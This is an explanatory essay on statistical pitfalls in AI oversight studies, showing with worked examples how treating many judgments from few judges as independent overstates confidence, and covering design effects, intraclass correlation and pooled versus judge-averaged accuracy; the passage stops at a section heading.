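# Counting judges, not judgments: clustering and overstated confidence in AI oversight studies

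## What an oversight study measures, and what counts as a replicate

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on questions where the supervisor cannot check the answer directly. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, which are procedures for a less informed judge to evaluate the answers of a better informed or more capable system. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. In consultancy, the usual baseline, one expert argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. The judge can be a person or an AI model.

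To test whether a protocol works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, pairing each correct answer with a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation that the interface marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and gave a probability for each answer every round. The judge also decided when to stop, losing a little of their score for each extra round. In the consultancy sessions, a single expert defended one of the two answers, with a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one.

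A session like this produces one judgment, which is one judge's verdict on one question under one protocol. Protocol accuracy is the share of judgments under a protocol that pick the correct answer. A finding that debate beats consultancy usually comes from comparing the accuracies of the two protocols.

Adding a judge to a study takes a lot of work, because judges must be screened and trained and their sessions are long. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers rated 56 of 144 applicants as strong hires, then used pilot results to find the accurate ones. The judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) worked through five weeks of preliminary batches before a four-week test phase. Getting another judgment from a trained judge takes far less work than getting a first judgment from someone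 new, so studies tend to collect many judgments from few judges.

A study can collect one decision from each person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 decisions from 507 people, but its 75,000 or more machine decisions came from a small set of AI models.

### Twelve judges, 3,000 judgments

Suppose twelve judges each judge 250 debates, for a total of 3,000 judgments. Their individual accuracies are 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 78, 74, 72, 68 and 66%. The protocol accuracy is 80%, or 2,400 correct judgments out of 3,000.

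The team can measure the precision of its 80% estimate by its standard error, the typical amount the estimate would vary if the team repeated the study many times. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, and 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. For a share p of n independent judgments, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/3,000), or 0.73 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.4 points, so the team reports 80 ± 1.4%, an interval from 78.6% to 81.4%.

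The formula holds only for independent judgments, meaning that learning whether one judgment is right doesn't change the chances that any other is right. The judgments here are not independent. Someone who has watched the weakest judge miss 17 of the first 50 questions will expect that judge to miss many of the next 50, and will expect fewer misses from the judge who is right 92% of the time. Michael and colleagues guarded against one source of dependence by letting each participant judge only one question per story, so that nobody carried knowledge of a plot from one session to the next. But each judge still brings the same reading skill, patience and tendency to believe confident debaters to every session. The standard error of 0.73 is therefore a naive standard error, one computed as if all 3,000 judgments were independent.

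Twelve other judges, hired in the same way and given the same amount of work, may not average between 78.6 and 81.4%. If the team had recruited a second judge at 92% instead of the one at 66%, the average would have been 82.2%, which is outside the interval. Only one of the original twelve judges, at exactly 80%, falls inside it, but this is weak evidence because an average over twelve people varies less than a single person does. How much the average would vary between panels depends on the design effect, the factor by which shared skill and habits inflate the variance of the estimate.

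### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists ran into the same problem with ponds and fields. The standard account, *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984), starts with an experimenter who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in a lake at a depth of one metre or ten. The experimenter sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot on the one-metre line and eight at a single spot on the ten-metre line, waits a month, weighs what is left and runs a significance test on the sixteen bags.

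If the test finds a difference, the difference is between two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, because of a current or a patch of mud, and sixteen bags in two places provide no information about that variation. The experimental units are the places where the bags lie, with one place per depth, and the bags, as Hurlbert puts it, are only measuring instruments. A replicate, in this sense, is an independent repetition of the unit over which the claim generalises. Eight bags in one place are therefore eight measurements of one replicate. For a claim about judges in general, 250 judgments by one judge are much like 250 measurements of one replicate.

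Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment, however many samples there are, or when the replicates "are not statistically independent". Strictly, this covers only tests, and 80 ± 1.4% is not a test. But Hurlbert calls it implicit pseudoreplication when a paper reports standard errors or confidence intervals computed within units and then discusses treatment effects as though those intervals established those effects. An oversight study that compares two naive intervals and points out that they don't overlap fits this description.

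A later example in the same paper is closer to a team pooling verdicts. It uses four one-hectare plots, two with fox-proof fences and two without, to test whether foxes change the sex ratio of the mice. A1 and A2 are the plots under one condition, and B1 and B2 are the plots under the other. The invented catches are as follows.

| Plot | Males | Females | Share male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
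| A2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| B1 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| B2 | 97 | 130 | 43% |

Pooled, the A plots have 61% males and the B plots 44%. A chi-square test on the 303 mice gives a p-value below 0.05 (the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if foxes made no difference), so the experimenter concludes that foxes matter. But B1 looks just like the A plots, and the whole result comes from B2. A t-test on the four plot percentages, one of the analyses Hurlbert recommends, gives a p-value near 0.5. Hurlbert calls this error sacrificial pseudoreplication, because the data contained the variation between plots and pooling discarded it. Most oversight studies are in the same position, since their records show which judge gave which verdict and that information is lost only when the verdicts are pooled.

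Hurlbert surveyed ecological field experiments and found this mistake in 48 of the 101 that used inferential statistics. R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, also made it in a 1923 potato trial, when he tested for an effect of manure that had all been spread on one half of the field.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes pseudoreplication as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. Ten rats tested on three consecutive days yield thirty measurements but only ten independent samples. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers sometimes resist counting only independent samples because their hypothesis is about the pseudoreplicates. For example, a researcher who treats pregnant rodents to study the offspring wants to count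 the offspring. Oversight researchers face the same temptation because they are interested in the verdicts, not the particular people who gave them.

*Remedies for pseudoreplication*, a fisheries paper, defines the error in more statistical terms, as a failure of the analysis to incorporate the true structure of randomness in the data. Fish in one net tend to be of similar size, so a sample of fish depends on chance at two levels, which nets the crew hauled in and which fish were in them. Statisticians call the net a random factor because the observed nets stand for a wider set that the crew might have drawn. By this definition, pseudoreplication means using a model that leaves out a random factor or puts it in the wrong place. In the running example, the missing factor is the judge. The leaf-bag study could be fixed only by going back to the lake, but here the analyst has twelve judges on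 record and can add the judge to the model.

The error still occurs in AI evaluation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that earlier work on how many ratings an evaluation needs had treated ratings of different items as independent, although most raters rate many items. They simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of them deliberately degraded, using a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same people across conversations. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a machine-learning paper, demonstrates the error with training runs in place of raters. The same average differences are significant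 at the conventional threshold when the analysis counts 90 pairs of results as independent, but not when it corrects that count, which is inflated roughly tenfold.

### Bias, disagreement and small samples

Sampling bias is a different problem from pseudoreplication. If a team keeps only its strongest applicants, its judges will probably do better than the public would, making the 80% too high as an estimate for the public. Pseudoreplication doesn't change the 80%, but it makes the ± 1.4 too small. Choosing the twelve judges at random from the whole population would remove the hiring bias, but the interval would still be too narrow, because each judge would still bring the same skill to 250 questions. An analyst can correct the interval from the existing data, but not the hiring bias, because the data don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. Hurlbert accordingly places the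 fault in the combination of a design with an unsuitable analysis, so asking twelve people for 250 judgments each is not a mistake in itself.

Agreement between judges measures how often they give the same verdict on the same question, which is different from whether they are equally accurate. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on everything if they miss the same questions, but on only 60% of questions if they never miss the same one. In both cases, knowing which judge gave a verdict doesn't help predict whether it was right. Judges who differ in accuracy, however, must disagree on some questions. If one is right 92% of the time and the other 66%, they disagree on at least 26% of the questions they share. A study can therefore report low agreement without having a problem with its standard errors, and fairly high agreement doesn't show that the judges are equally accurate.

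A study can also have too little data. If 24 of 30 judgments from 30 different people are correct, the interval is about 80 ± 14%. That is too wide to be of much use, but it reflects the uncertainty accurately, and more judgments from more people will narrow it. More judgments from the same people make pseudoreplication worse. Hurlbert works this out for a field whose two halves hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. Someone sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares the halves with a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 6% with 3 samples from each half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300, because more samples make the test better at detecting a difference that was there before the spraying. If the experimenter instead divides the field into small plots and randomly chooses which to spray, the rate stays at 5% however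 many plots there are.

Similarly, if each of the twelve judges assessed 2,500 debates instead of 250, the naive margin of error would fall from 1.4 points to under 0.5, but replacing one weak judge with a strong one would still change the average by 2.2 points.

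## How correlation within a judge shrinks the information

The 80% would vary from one panel of judges to another, by an amount that depends mainly on how much judges differ in accuracy and how many are on the panel. The number of judgments from each judge matters much less than the naive formula implies. Splitting the variance of a single judgment into two parts shows why.

### Variance between judges and within them

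Score each judgment 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When a share p of judgments is correct, the variance of this score is p(1 − p), which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the running example. Some of that variance exists because judges have different accuracies. Write p_j for the accuracy of judge j, and σ_b² for the variance of these accuracies around their mean p. The rest exists because even a judge of constant accuracy gets some questions right and others wrong, which contributes p_j(1 − p_j) for judge j. The two parts add up to the total:

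p(1 − p) = σ_b² + the average of p_j(1 − p_j)

For the twelve judges, 0.16 = 0.0067 + 0.1533. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share that lies between judges:

ρ = σ_b² / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0067 / 0.16 ≈ 0.042

R. A. Fisher introduced the measure to study how closely siblings resemble each other, according to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*. Here it is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge, assuming that nothing links them except that judge's accuracy. The chance that both are correct is p_j², which averages p² + σ_b² over all judges. For two judgments by different judges, the chance is p². The difference, σ_b², is the covariance of two judgments by one judge, and dividing it by the variance p(1 − p) gives ρ again.

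A correlation of 0.042 is hard to notice when reading through the verdicts. If one judgment by an unknown member of the panel is correct, the chance that another by the same person is correct is 80.8%, compared with 76.6% if the first is wrong. But 250 judgments by one judge form 31,125 pairs, and every pair adds a little to the variance of that judge's total number of correct judgments.

### The design effect

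The derivation here follows the statistician Maurice Kendall's foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975). Suppose one judge gives m judgments, each with variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

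If the judgments were independent, the variance would be mv, so correlation multiplies it by the bracket. Now add up J judges who each give m judgments. Different judges are independent of each other, so their variances add, and the total is J times as large with or without correlation. Turning the total into an average divides both versions by (Jm)². The bracket is still there at the end, and it is the design effect:

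design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, as Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. Kish's clusters were places. Interviewers save on travel by visiting many households in one village, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. Lynn and Gabler, two survey methodologists, trace the formula itself to the same 1965 work and point out that it requires every cluster to contribute the same number of observations. (Unequal contributions make the design effect larger.)

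Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise. For the twelve judges, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.042, or about 11.5, so the 3,000 judgments have an effective sample size of about 260. The standard error grows by a factor of √11.5, from 0.73 to 2.5 percentage points. As a check, the standard deviation of the twelve judges' accuracies is 8.6 points, and dividing it by √12 also gives 2.5. The team's 80 ± 1.4% becomes 80 ± 4.8%, and the interval would be wider still after allowing for the variation being estimated from only twelve people.

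The effect on significance tests is larger than the change in margin might suggest. Suppose the team tests its 80% against a fixed benchmark, such as the accuracy of an older protocol, and judges' true average accuracy equals that benchmark. A nominal 5% test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 naive standard errors, or 1.43 points, from the benchmark. But the true standard error is 2.5 points, so 1.43 points is only 0.58 standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls further than that from the benchmark about 56% of the time, so the team would more likely than not report a difference that doesn't exist.

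AI researchers also use the formula. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to coding experiments, treating each task as a cluster and repeated runs on that task as its members.

### More judgments or more judges

The variance of the estimated accuracy can be rearranged as

p(1 − p) × [ρ/J + (1 − ρ)/(Jm)]

Collecting more judgments from each judge reduces only the second term. The first term falls only when J rises, and in the running example it already accounts for more than nine tenths of the variance. As m grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of J/ρ. For twelve judges with a ρ of 0.042, the ceiling is about 286, so the team would gain fewer than 30 effective judgments over the 260 it has now, however many more judgments it collected from the same judges.

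If the team doubles the judgments per judge to 500, it gets about 274 effective judgments. If it recruits twelve more judges and gives them 250 debates each, it gets about 525. Both options bring the raw total to 6,000.

The ceiling can put a research goal out of reach. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates that a team comparing two AI models needs about 731 preference judgments for a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one of them 56% of the time. That figure assumes the judgments are independent, and Lee warns that dependence can only reduce the effective sample size. A negative correlation would increase it, but Kalton and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. If ρ were 0.042 for such preferences too, no number of judgments from twelve people would be enough. The team would need at least 31 people, and with only 31, each would have to give an enormous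 number of judgments. With 50 people, 37 judgments each would be enough.

New judges are expensive, though, so the best design depends on costs. Let C be the cost of adding a judge, including recruitment and training, and c the cost of one judgment. A study then costs J(C + cm), and a fixed budget pays for a number of judges proportional to 1/(C + cm). Substituting this for J makes the variance proportional to

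(C + cm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on m. One is cρm, the price of wasting judgments on the same people, and it rises with m. The other is C(1 − ρ)/m, the price of training people and then hardly using them, and it falls with m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √[(C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If adding a judge costs as much as 40 judgments, the best number of judgments per judge in the running example is about 30. The existing study, with 12 judges making 250 judgments each, costs as much as 12 × (40 + 250) = 3,480 judgments. The same money would buy 49 judges making 30 judgments each.

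| Design | Judgments | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 judges, 250 each | 3,000 | about 260 | 2.5 |
| 12 judges, 500 each | 6,000 | about 274 | 2.4 |
| 24 judges, 250 each | 6,000 | about 525 | 1.7 |
| 49 judges, 30 each | 1,470 | about 660 | 1.6 |

For the same price, the last design collects half as many judgments as the first but provides about two and a half times as much information.

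Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, derive the same rule for household surveys. At a cost ratio of 40, their optimum is 63 interviews per cluster when ρ is 0.01, 31 when it is 0.04 and 19 when it is 0.10. A team that doesn't know ρ can therefore miss the optimum by a factor of two. In the running example, though, 15 or 60 judgments per judge would give up only about 11% of the effective sample size that 30 would provide. The 250 in the original design would give up much more. Kalton and colleagues call the cost model oversimplified and advise against using the formula uncritically. For judges, one obvious weakness is that the model treats C as constant, when each further judge may cost more to find once a team has hired the best applicants.

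### Estimating ρ from a dozen judges

Judges' observed accuracies vary more than their true accuracies, because each judge's score on a finite number of questions is partly luck. Analysis of variance removes this luck by comparing two mean squares. The mean square between judges is m times the sample variance of their observed accuracies, here 250 × 0.00735 = 1.84. The mean square within judges is the pooled variance of each judge's own right and wrong answers, here 0.154. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* estimates the between-cluster variance as the difference between the two mean squares divided by the cluster size. For the twelve judges, this is (1.84 − 0.154)/250, or 0.0067, so ρ is 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.154), or 0.042.

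If judges' scores vary less than chance alone would produce, the estimate is negative. Negative estimates are common in surveys, as Kalton and colleagues note, even though truly negative values are rare. An estimate of zero or less from a small panel is therefore poor evidence that the judges are equally good.

An analyst with data on several protocols should estimate ρ separately for each. Otherwise, if some people judged only debates and others only consultancies, any gap between the protocols would look like a difference between judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids a similar mistake with repeated verdicts by language models, where the item is the cluster. It computes the design effect separately for correct and incorrect responses, because pooling them would make an accurate model's verdicts seem far more correlated than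 they are.

Twelve judges provide only eleven independent comparisons for estimating how much judges vary, however careful the method. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed across judges, a 95% confidence interval for ρ in the running example runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. The design effect is about 6 at the lower limit and 30 at the upper, giving effective sample sizes of about 500 and 100. Collecting more judgments per judge hardly narrows this range, because it only measures the same twelve accuracies more exactly. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* reports that estimates of ρ in medical trials are also often very imprecise when there are few clusters. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, cite a trial of group therapy that produced thirty estimates of ρ. The estimates averaged 0.044, but the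 largest was 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.67.

The 260 effective judgments give a standard error of about 2.5 points, the same as if 260 people had each given one judgment. With 260 people, the team would know that figure quite accurately, but with twelve it is a rough estimate. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) counts only the people for claims about new people, which gives a sample size of twelve here. The figure of 260 describes the precision of the average, while twelve is the number of people from whom the team can learn how judges differ.

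### The logit scale and the probability scale

Many analysts estimate variation between judges with a mixed logit, a logistic regression that gives each judge a separate random effect. It models the log-odds of a correct judgment, ln[p_j/(1 − p_j)], as an overall constant plus a term for judge j, and it estimates the variance σ² of those terms across judges. Software often turns this into an intraclass correlation with the formula

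σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where π²/3 is about 3.29. This is a different quantity from the ρ in the design effect. Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009), who review definitions in *The Intra‐Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials*, call the precise meaning of the coefficient "somewhat elusive" for outcomes that are not normally distributed.

The formula with 3.29 assumes a hypothetical continuous score behind each judgment. The score is the sum of the judge's own term and random noise with variance 3.29, and the judgment is correct when the score is above zero. The formula gives the correlation between two such scores by one judge. But the study records only whether each score was above zero, which discards much of what the scores had in common, so the correlation between recorded outcomes is lower. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which a correlation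 of 0.6 between normally distributed scores shrinks to 0.32 between yes-or-no indicators when the cutoff is at the 90% level.

For the twelve judges, a mixed logit model would give a σ² of roughly 0.27. The logit-scale correlation is then 0.27/(0.27 + 3.29), or 0.076, nearly twice the probability-scale value of 0.042. An analyst who mistakenly used 0.076 in the design effect would get about 20 instead of 11.5, and about 150 effective judgments instead of 260, which in this case would make the team too cautious.

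Confusing the logit-scale and probability-scale correlations can badly distort a calculation when outcomes are rare. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, estimated both for diabetes patients in 430 British general practices. For common outcomes, such as high blood pressure, the median correlation was 0.037 on the logit scale and 0.028 on the probability scale. For new diagnoses that affected about 1% of patients or fewer, the medians were 0.094 and 0.003. The gap was widest for stroke, at 0.274 and 0.010. In a practice of 241 patients, the median size, those two values give design effects of 67 and 3.4.

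To convert properly, Roberts and colleagues average over the distribution of the random effects. The analyst first computes π₁, the probability that one judgment is correct, by averaging each possible judge's accuracy. Averaging the square of that accuracy gives π₁₁, the probability that two judgments by the same judge are both correct. Then

ρ = (π₁₁ − π₁²) / [π₁(1 − π₁)]

which is the covariance over the variance, as before. The averages need numerical integration, but standard software can do it. A simpler alternative is to fit a linear model to the zeros and ones, as Martin and colleagues did for their probability-scale values.

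The probability-scale ρ has its own drawback, because it changes with average accuracy. The same change in log-odds shifts a judge's accuracy far more at 50% than at 98%, where it has almost no effect. A σ² of 0.27 gives a ρ of about 0.042 at 80% accuracy but only about 0.006 at 98%. A team planning a study with much easier questions should therefore carry over σ² from the earlier study and convert it to ρ at the new accuracy. Martin and colleagues discuss the view that comparisons of how strongly outcomes cluster should use the logit scale for this reason. They accept that the probability scale needs care in such comparisons but insist on it for calculating sample sizes.

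### Whether a small ρ matters

Most measured values of ρ are small. In household surveys, Kalton and colleagues put it near zero for age and sex, at 0.03 to 0.05 for many other variables, and high for things that a whole village shares, such as access to a clinic. Aliaga and Ren found an average of 0.06 over selected indicators from 48 surveys. In medicine, Stuart, Becque and colleagues calculated 55 values from 17 trials in which the cluster was a doctor's practice (*Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, 2020). The median was 0.016, and a tenth of the values were above 0.08. The values for yes-or-no outcomes came from logistic models, so some would be lower on the probability scale. An earlier collection of 145 values that they cite has a median of 0.045 and a maximum of 0.28.

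The invented panel's 0.042 is unremarkable by these standards, but a village or a medical practice is not much like a judge. Diagnostic reading is closer, because a few specialists each give very many verdicts. However, studies of it tend to measure agreement between two readers, which doesn't determine ρ. For example, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, compared several measures of agreement on the mammograms of 401,682 women.

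No value of ρ, even one this low, is negligible for every study, because the design effect depends on ρ multiplied by m − 1. Published rules of thumb nevertheless encourage researchers to leave clustering out of the analysis when ρ is low. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* repeats cutoffs under which any intraclass correlation below 0.50 counts as low. The next table gives the design effect for several combinations of ρ and m, with the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test against a fixed benchmark in brackets.

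| Judgments per judge | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.042 | ρ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 (6%) | 1.4 (9%) | 1.9 (16%) |
| 50 | 1.5 (11%) | 3.1 (26%) | 5.9 (42%) |
| 250 | 3.5 (29%) | 11.5 (56%) | 25.9 (70%) |

In a survey with ten or twenty interviews per village, a researcher can reasonably treat a ρ of 0.01 as harmless. With 250 judgments per judge, the same ρ makes false alarms almost six times as common as they should be. Radiologists can make far more judgments than that. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a screening programme in which two radiologists from a group of eight read each of 106,093 mammograms, or about 26,500 readings per radiologist if they shared the work equally. At that volume, a ρ of 0.001 would produce a design effect of about 27.

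For the same reason, Kish and colleagues recommend carrying ρ over from one survey to the next, rather than the design effect. One of their examples has a design effect of 5.9 with 50 people per cluster, which implies a ρ of 0.10. For a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the sample, the design effect falls to about 2, even though they assume a slightly higher ρ for subgroups. A debate study that reported only a design effect of 11.5 would mislead a team planning to collect 30 judgments per judge, whose design effect would be 2.2.

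Ignoring ρ is safe when (m − 1)ρ is far below 1. At a ρ of 0.042, a team could take at most three judgments from each judge and keep the naive standard error within 5% of the true one. With a single judgment per person, as in the human part of the study by Carro and colleagues, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is. Clustering can also matter less for a comparison than for an average. Stuart and colleagues show that when every practice divides its patients equally between two treatments, the design effect for the difference between treatments is 1 − ρ, slightly below 1.

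## When two or three judges supply most of the data

The design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes that each judge contributes equally, but a few people often do far more than the rest. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments labelled for sentiment and bias, 170 people contributed an average of 113.7 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a steeper imbalance in CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 questions for testing language models, where five of the 132 writers produced about 70% of the questions. Those people wrote questions instead of judging answers, but the hiring is similar in that a team screens applicants and then relies heavily on a few good ones.

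Suppose the twelve judges in the running example keep their accuracies but split the 3,000 debates differently. The two most accurate, at 92% and 90%, judge 1,000 debates each, and the other ten judge 100 each.

### The design effect for unequal contributions

Let judge j give n_j judgments. By the same argument as before, the total for that judge has variance n_j v[1 + (n_j − 1)ρ]. Adding up the judges and dividing by Σn_j v, the variance under independence, gives

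design effect = 1 + (Σn_j²/Σn_j − 1)ρ

So Σn_j²/Σn_j replaces m. It is the average number of judgments given by the judge behind a randomly chosen judgment. It is larger than the plain mean whenever judges contribute different numbers of judgments, because a randomly chosen judgment is more likely to come from a judge who gave many. In the example, two thirds of the judgments come from people who gave 1,000 each and one third from people who gave 100 each, so the figure is 700, although the plain mean is still 250. With ρ at 0.042, the design effect rises from 11.5 to 30.4.

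*The Exceedance Design Effect* expresses the same quantity as the mean contribution times (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by their mean. Here CV² is 1.8.

As a shortcut, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests calculating the design effect from the plain mean cluster size when sizes vary little, or from the largest cluster size to be cautious. Neither is much use for these judges, because the mean would give a design effect of 11.5 and the maximum would give 43.

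Surveys rarely face this problem, because their designers control how many interviews each place receives. Lynn and Gabler (2004), in *Approximations to b\*, in the Prediction of Design Effects Due to Clustering*, compared the mean number of interviews per cluster with the correct figure, which also allows for survey weights, in 15 countries of the European Social Survey. The two differed by less than 1.2 interviews in 14 countries. In Norway, where the design produced clusters of very different sizes, the mean was 18.9 and the correct figure was 30.0.

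The effective number of judges expresses the imbalance as a head count:

effective number of judges = (Σn_j)²/Σn_j²

The effective number of judges is 12 when twelve judges contribute equally. In the concentrated example it is 9,000,000/2,100,000, or 4.3. This number replaces J in the variance formula of the previous section, so the ceiling on the effective sample size falls from about 286 to about 102. If one judge supplies half the data, the effective number stays below 4, however many others take part. For the 132 writers of CommonsenseQA, the shares of the top five alone imply an effective number of at most 10.

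| | 250 judgments each | Two judges give 1,000, ten give 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective number of judges | 12 | 4.3 |
| Design effect | 11.5 | 30.4 |
| Effective sample size | about 260 | about 99 |
| Share of all judgments correct | 80% | 86.6% |
| Its naive standard error (points) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Its model-based standard error (points) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Average of the twelve accuracies | 80% | 80% |

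The naive standard error goes down slightly, because a proportion near 87% varies less than one near 80%. A team using this standard error would report its more concentrated data as more precise.

The model-based figure of 4.0 uses the variance of 0.16 and the ρ of 0.042 from the balanced example, and it assumes that workload is unrelated to accuracy. That assumption looks doubtful here. If the team had assigned the two large workloads at random, the chance of both going to the two best judges would have been 1 in 66. *The Exceedance Design Effect* warns that the formula can err in either direction when workload and accuracy are related. The 4.0 is still a far better guide than 0.6, but the relation also makes it unclear what the 86.6% measures.

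### Two different accuracies

In the concentrated data, the protocol's pooled accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 2,598 out of 3,000, or 86.6%. Judge-averaged accuracy is the mean of the judges' individual accuracies, 80%, and measures how often a typical member of the panel is right. Pooled accuracy rose by 6.6 points between the two versions of the example, although no judge's skill changed.

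The gap has an exact formula:

pooled accuracy − judge-averaged accuracy = r × CV × s

Here r is the correlation across judges between workload and accuracy, CV is the coefficient of variation of the workloads, and s is the standard deviation of the accuracies. In the example, the gap is 0.60 × 1.34 × 8.2, or 6.6 points. The gap disappears if workloads are equal, if judges are equally accurate, or if workload and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the busiest judges were the least accurate, pooled accuracy would underestimate the accuracy of a typical judge.

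Medical statisticians distinguish the same two quantities in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or practices to a treatment. An analysis can give equal weight to every patient or to every hospital. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) treats these as two distinct parameters, which differ when the treatment effect varies with cluster size. The choice can change a trial's conclusion. In an example from *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, the odds ratio for the treatment was 1.65 with participants weighted equally (95% interval 1.02 to 2.67) and 1.38 with clusters weighted equally (0.87 to 2.19). Only the participant-weighted result was statistically significant, because its interval excludes 1, the odds ratio for no effect.

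Whether an oversight study should report pooled or judge-averaged accuracy depends on its claim. A company that will keep the same people on the same workloads, and wants to know what share of its verdicts will be correct, needs pooled accuracy. A paper claiming that debate helps people find the truth needs judge-averaged accuracy, since its readers will picture an ordinary judge. Comparisons across studies also need judge-averaged accuracy, since pooled figures could differ merely because one team's best judge had time for more judgments. Most published claims about debate concern people in general, so judge-averaged accuracy is usually the better headline figure.

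### Why busy judges may be better or worse

Statisticians call cluster size informative when the outcomes depend on it. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) gives the example of radiation toxicity studies. Patients with more severe cancer receive more rounds of radiation and are therefore measured more often, so an average over all measurements gives them more weight. A judge's workload could also be informative, in several ways.

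The judges who supply most of the data may work faster than the rest. Michael and colleagues report that some participants worked much faster than others, and that the time people had for judging varied with their other obligations. Fast judges might be skilled or careless, so we can't infer the direction of the bias from speed alone. *Data Bias Management* (2023) cites research finding that the few heavy editors of Wikidata, a collaborative database, contributed in substantially different ways from the many light ones.

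Choosing which judges to keep shifts the data more predictably towards good judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* kept only the better half of its 32 pilot judges. If a study like this pooled its pilot and main data, the dropped judges would have low accuracies and few judgments. Selection can favour accurate judges even when accuracy isn't a criterion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* cut its pool from 30 workers to 21 based on their agreement with the consensus and the quality of their written explanations, deliberately ignoring the correct answers. It then found that agreement ranked the workers in much the same order as accuracy did.

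Some judges are also researchers on the project. In the study by Michael and colleagues, six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, which had already piloted the protocol on itself. Such judges have had more practice and have a reason to put in extra hours. In the same study, the two best judges of human debates were right in all 36 that they judged between them. They averaged 18 debates each, while an even split of the 154 debates among 19 people would have been about 8. Two people can't establish a trend, but pooled accuracy would exceed judge-averaged accuracy if the more accurate judges also tended to judge more debates.

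Judging more debates can also make a judge more accurate. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, so those who judged more had more chances to learn from their mistakes. If this practice helped, a busy judge's accuracy partly reflects experience the others didn't have, and reweighting the judges doesn't remove that effect.

*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) develops formal tests for whether cluster size matters. With a dozen judges, such tests will detect only strong relations, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that workload is harmless.

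### Weighting judges equally

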